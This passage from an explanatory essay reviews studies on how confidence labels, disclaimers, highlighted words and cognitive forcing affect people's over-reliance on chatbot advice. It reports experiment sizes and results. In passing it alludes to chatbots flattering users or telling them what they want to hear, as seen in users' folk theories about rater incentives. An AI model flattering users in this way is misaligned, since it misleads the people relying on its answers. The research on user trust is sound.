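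Companies could also show how confident a chatbot is in an answer to help users decide when to check it, but users may misunderstand what that means. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users discussed designs for such indicators. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

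Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels and sources in an experiment with 5,151 people. These indicators slightly changed people's opinions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Their skepticism could be sensible when a mistake might harm someone, but it doesn't show that they could tell good medical advice from bad.

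### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people think harder about an answer. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group received ordinary advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group received an implicit answer, which was the reasoning without the conclusion.

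The table shows the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes reduced over-reliance to some degree, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed. None of the changes significantly improved any of the three reliance scores for the jars. The disclaimer's improvement, with a p-value of 0.04, was the only significant one in 12 such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

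The implicit answer shows that requiring extra effort can also make people less likely to follow good advice. In the jar task, participants had to finish the calculation to learn what GPT-4o recommended. They moved towards bad advice in 57% of cases, down from 85% with ordinary advice, but they also moved towards good advice less often (67%, down from 91%). Some probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort and kept their first guess.

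The disclaimer took almost no effort to read. Unlike the banners about flattery, it also told people what to do, though participants could do no more than rethink the problem, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, meaning that a permanent disclaimer may stop working as people get used to it, but each participant in their experiment saw only four pieces of advice.

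### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. Participants had to request the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating.

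People can still over-rely on a chatbot when they decide on an answer before seeing its advice. Everyone in an experiment by Bo and colleagues had to decide first, yet on the logic questions, those given ordinary advice followed it more than half the time when it was wrong.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific intervention with 214 people. Participants reviewed five texts drafted by GPT-4o, such as a news summary, along with the model's plan for writing each one. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, and another answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

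The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. The questions about assumptions may have worked because they covered each step of the plan, where the researchers had put the errors, whereas a user of a real chatbot wouldn't know where to look. The experiment also provides more evidence about accepting bad drafts than about rejecting good ones, since only two of the five drafts were free of planted errors and one of those was a short warm-up.

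Three kinds of cognitive forcing, however, failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research. The review also describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. This could help explain why DISARM's message-by-message flags worked, since reading a flag takes a second, while checking a fact, such as which animal first passed the mirror test, can take much longer.

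### Beliefs and habits

None of these studies asked people what they thought chatbots were rewarded for, so they can't show directly whether incentive-based theories lead to better checking. But a theory about flattery wouldn't lead users to suspect a chart that uses totals instead of averages, or a confident answer about elephants. Even users whose theory fits the error may not think checking is worth the effort.

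A folk theory may be more useful when it suggests an easy check. The Reddit user who stopped hinting at the answer they wanted only had to reword a question. Checking a medical claim against several studies takes far longer, and a theory about raters doesn't speed it up.

Defenders of teaching about incentives could reply that beliefs affect behavior slowly. Someone who learns at school that chatbots guess at obscure facts might start looking up dates and references, and still do so years later without remembering why. An hour-long experiment would not detect this effect. A survey might not detect it either, because by then people's checking would be routine and have little to do with their current trust. Pyae similarly describes trust changing slowly while habit sustains everyday checking.

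This would fit the large and stable differences between people in the study by Yazan and colleagues. But people could also pick up a habit of checking from a careful employer, or from the embarrassment of repeating a chatbot's mistake. People who knew more about AI didn't check more often, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge creates the habit.

Practice doesn't always create a habit of checking. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own response before they could see the AI's. When they no longer had to, they relied on the AI more, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort. The study was short and the task was unpopular, so months of practice that people found useful might have a different effect. The French pupils who had practiced questioning a chatbot were still asking more follow-up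 questions two days later, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the habit lasts.

Researchers could test the slow effect by randomly assigning people to a lesson about incentives and then, with their permission, recording for several months which of a chatbot's answers they looked up. They would also need to know which answers were wrong, because checking more often doesn't necessarily mean checking well. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 90% of messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Few people could keep checking all of these claims, so a useful habit would have to be selective.
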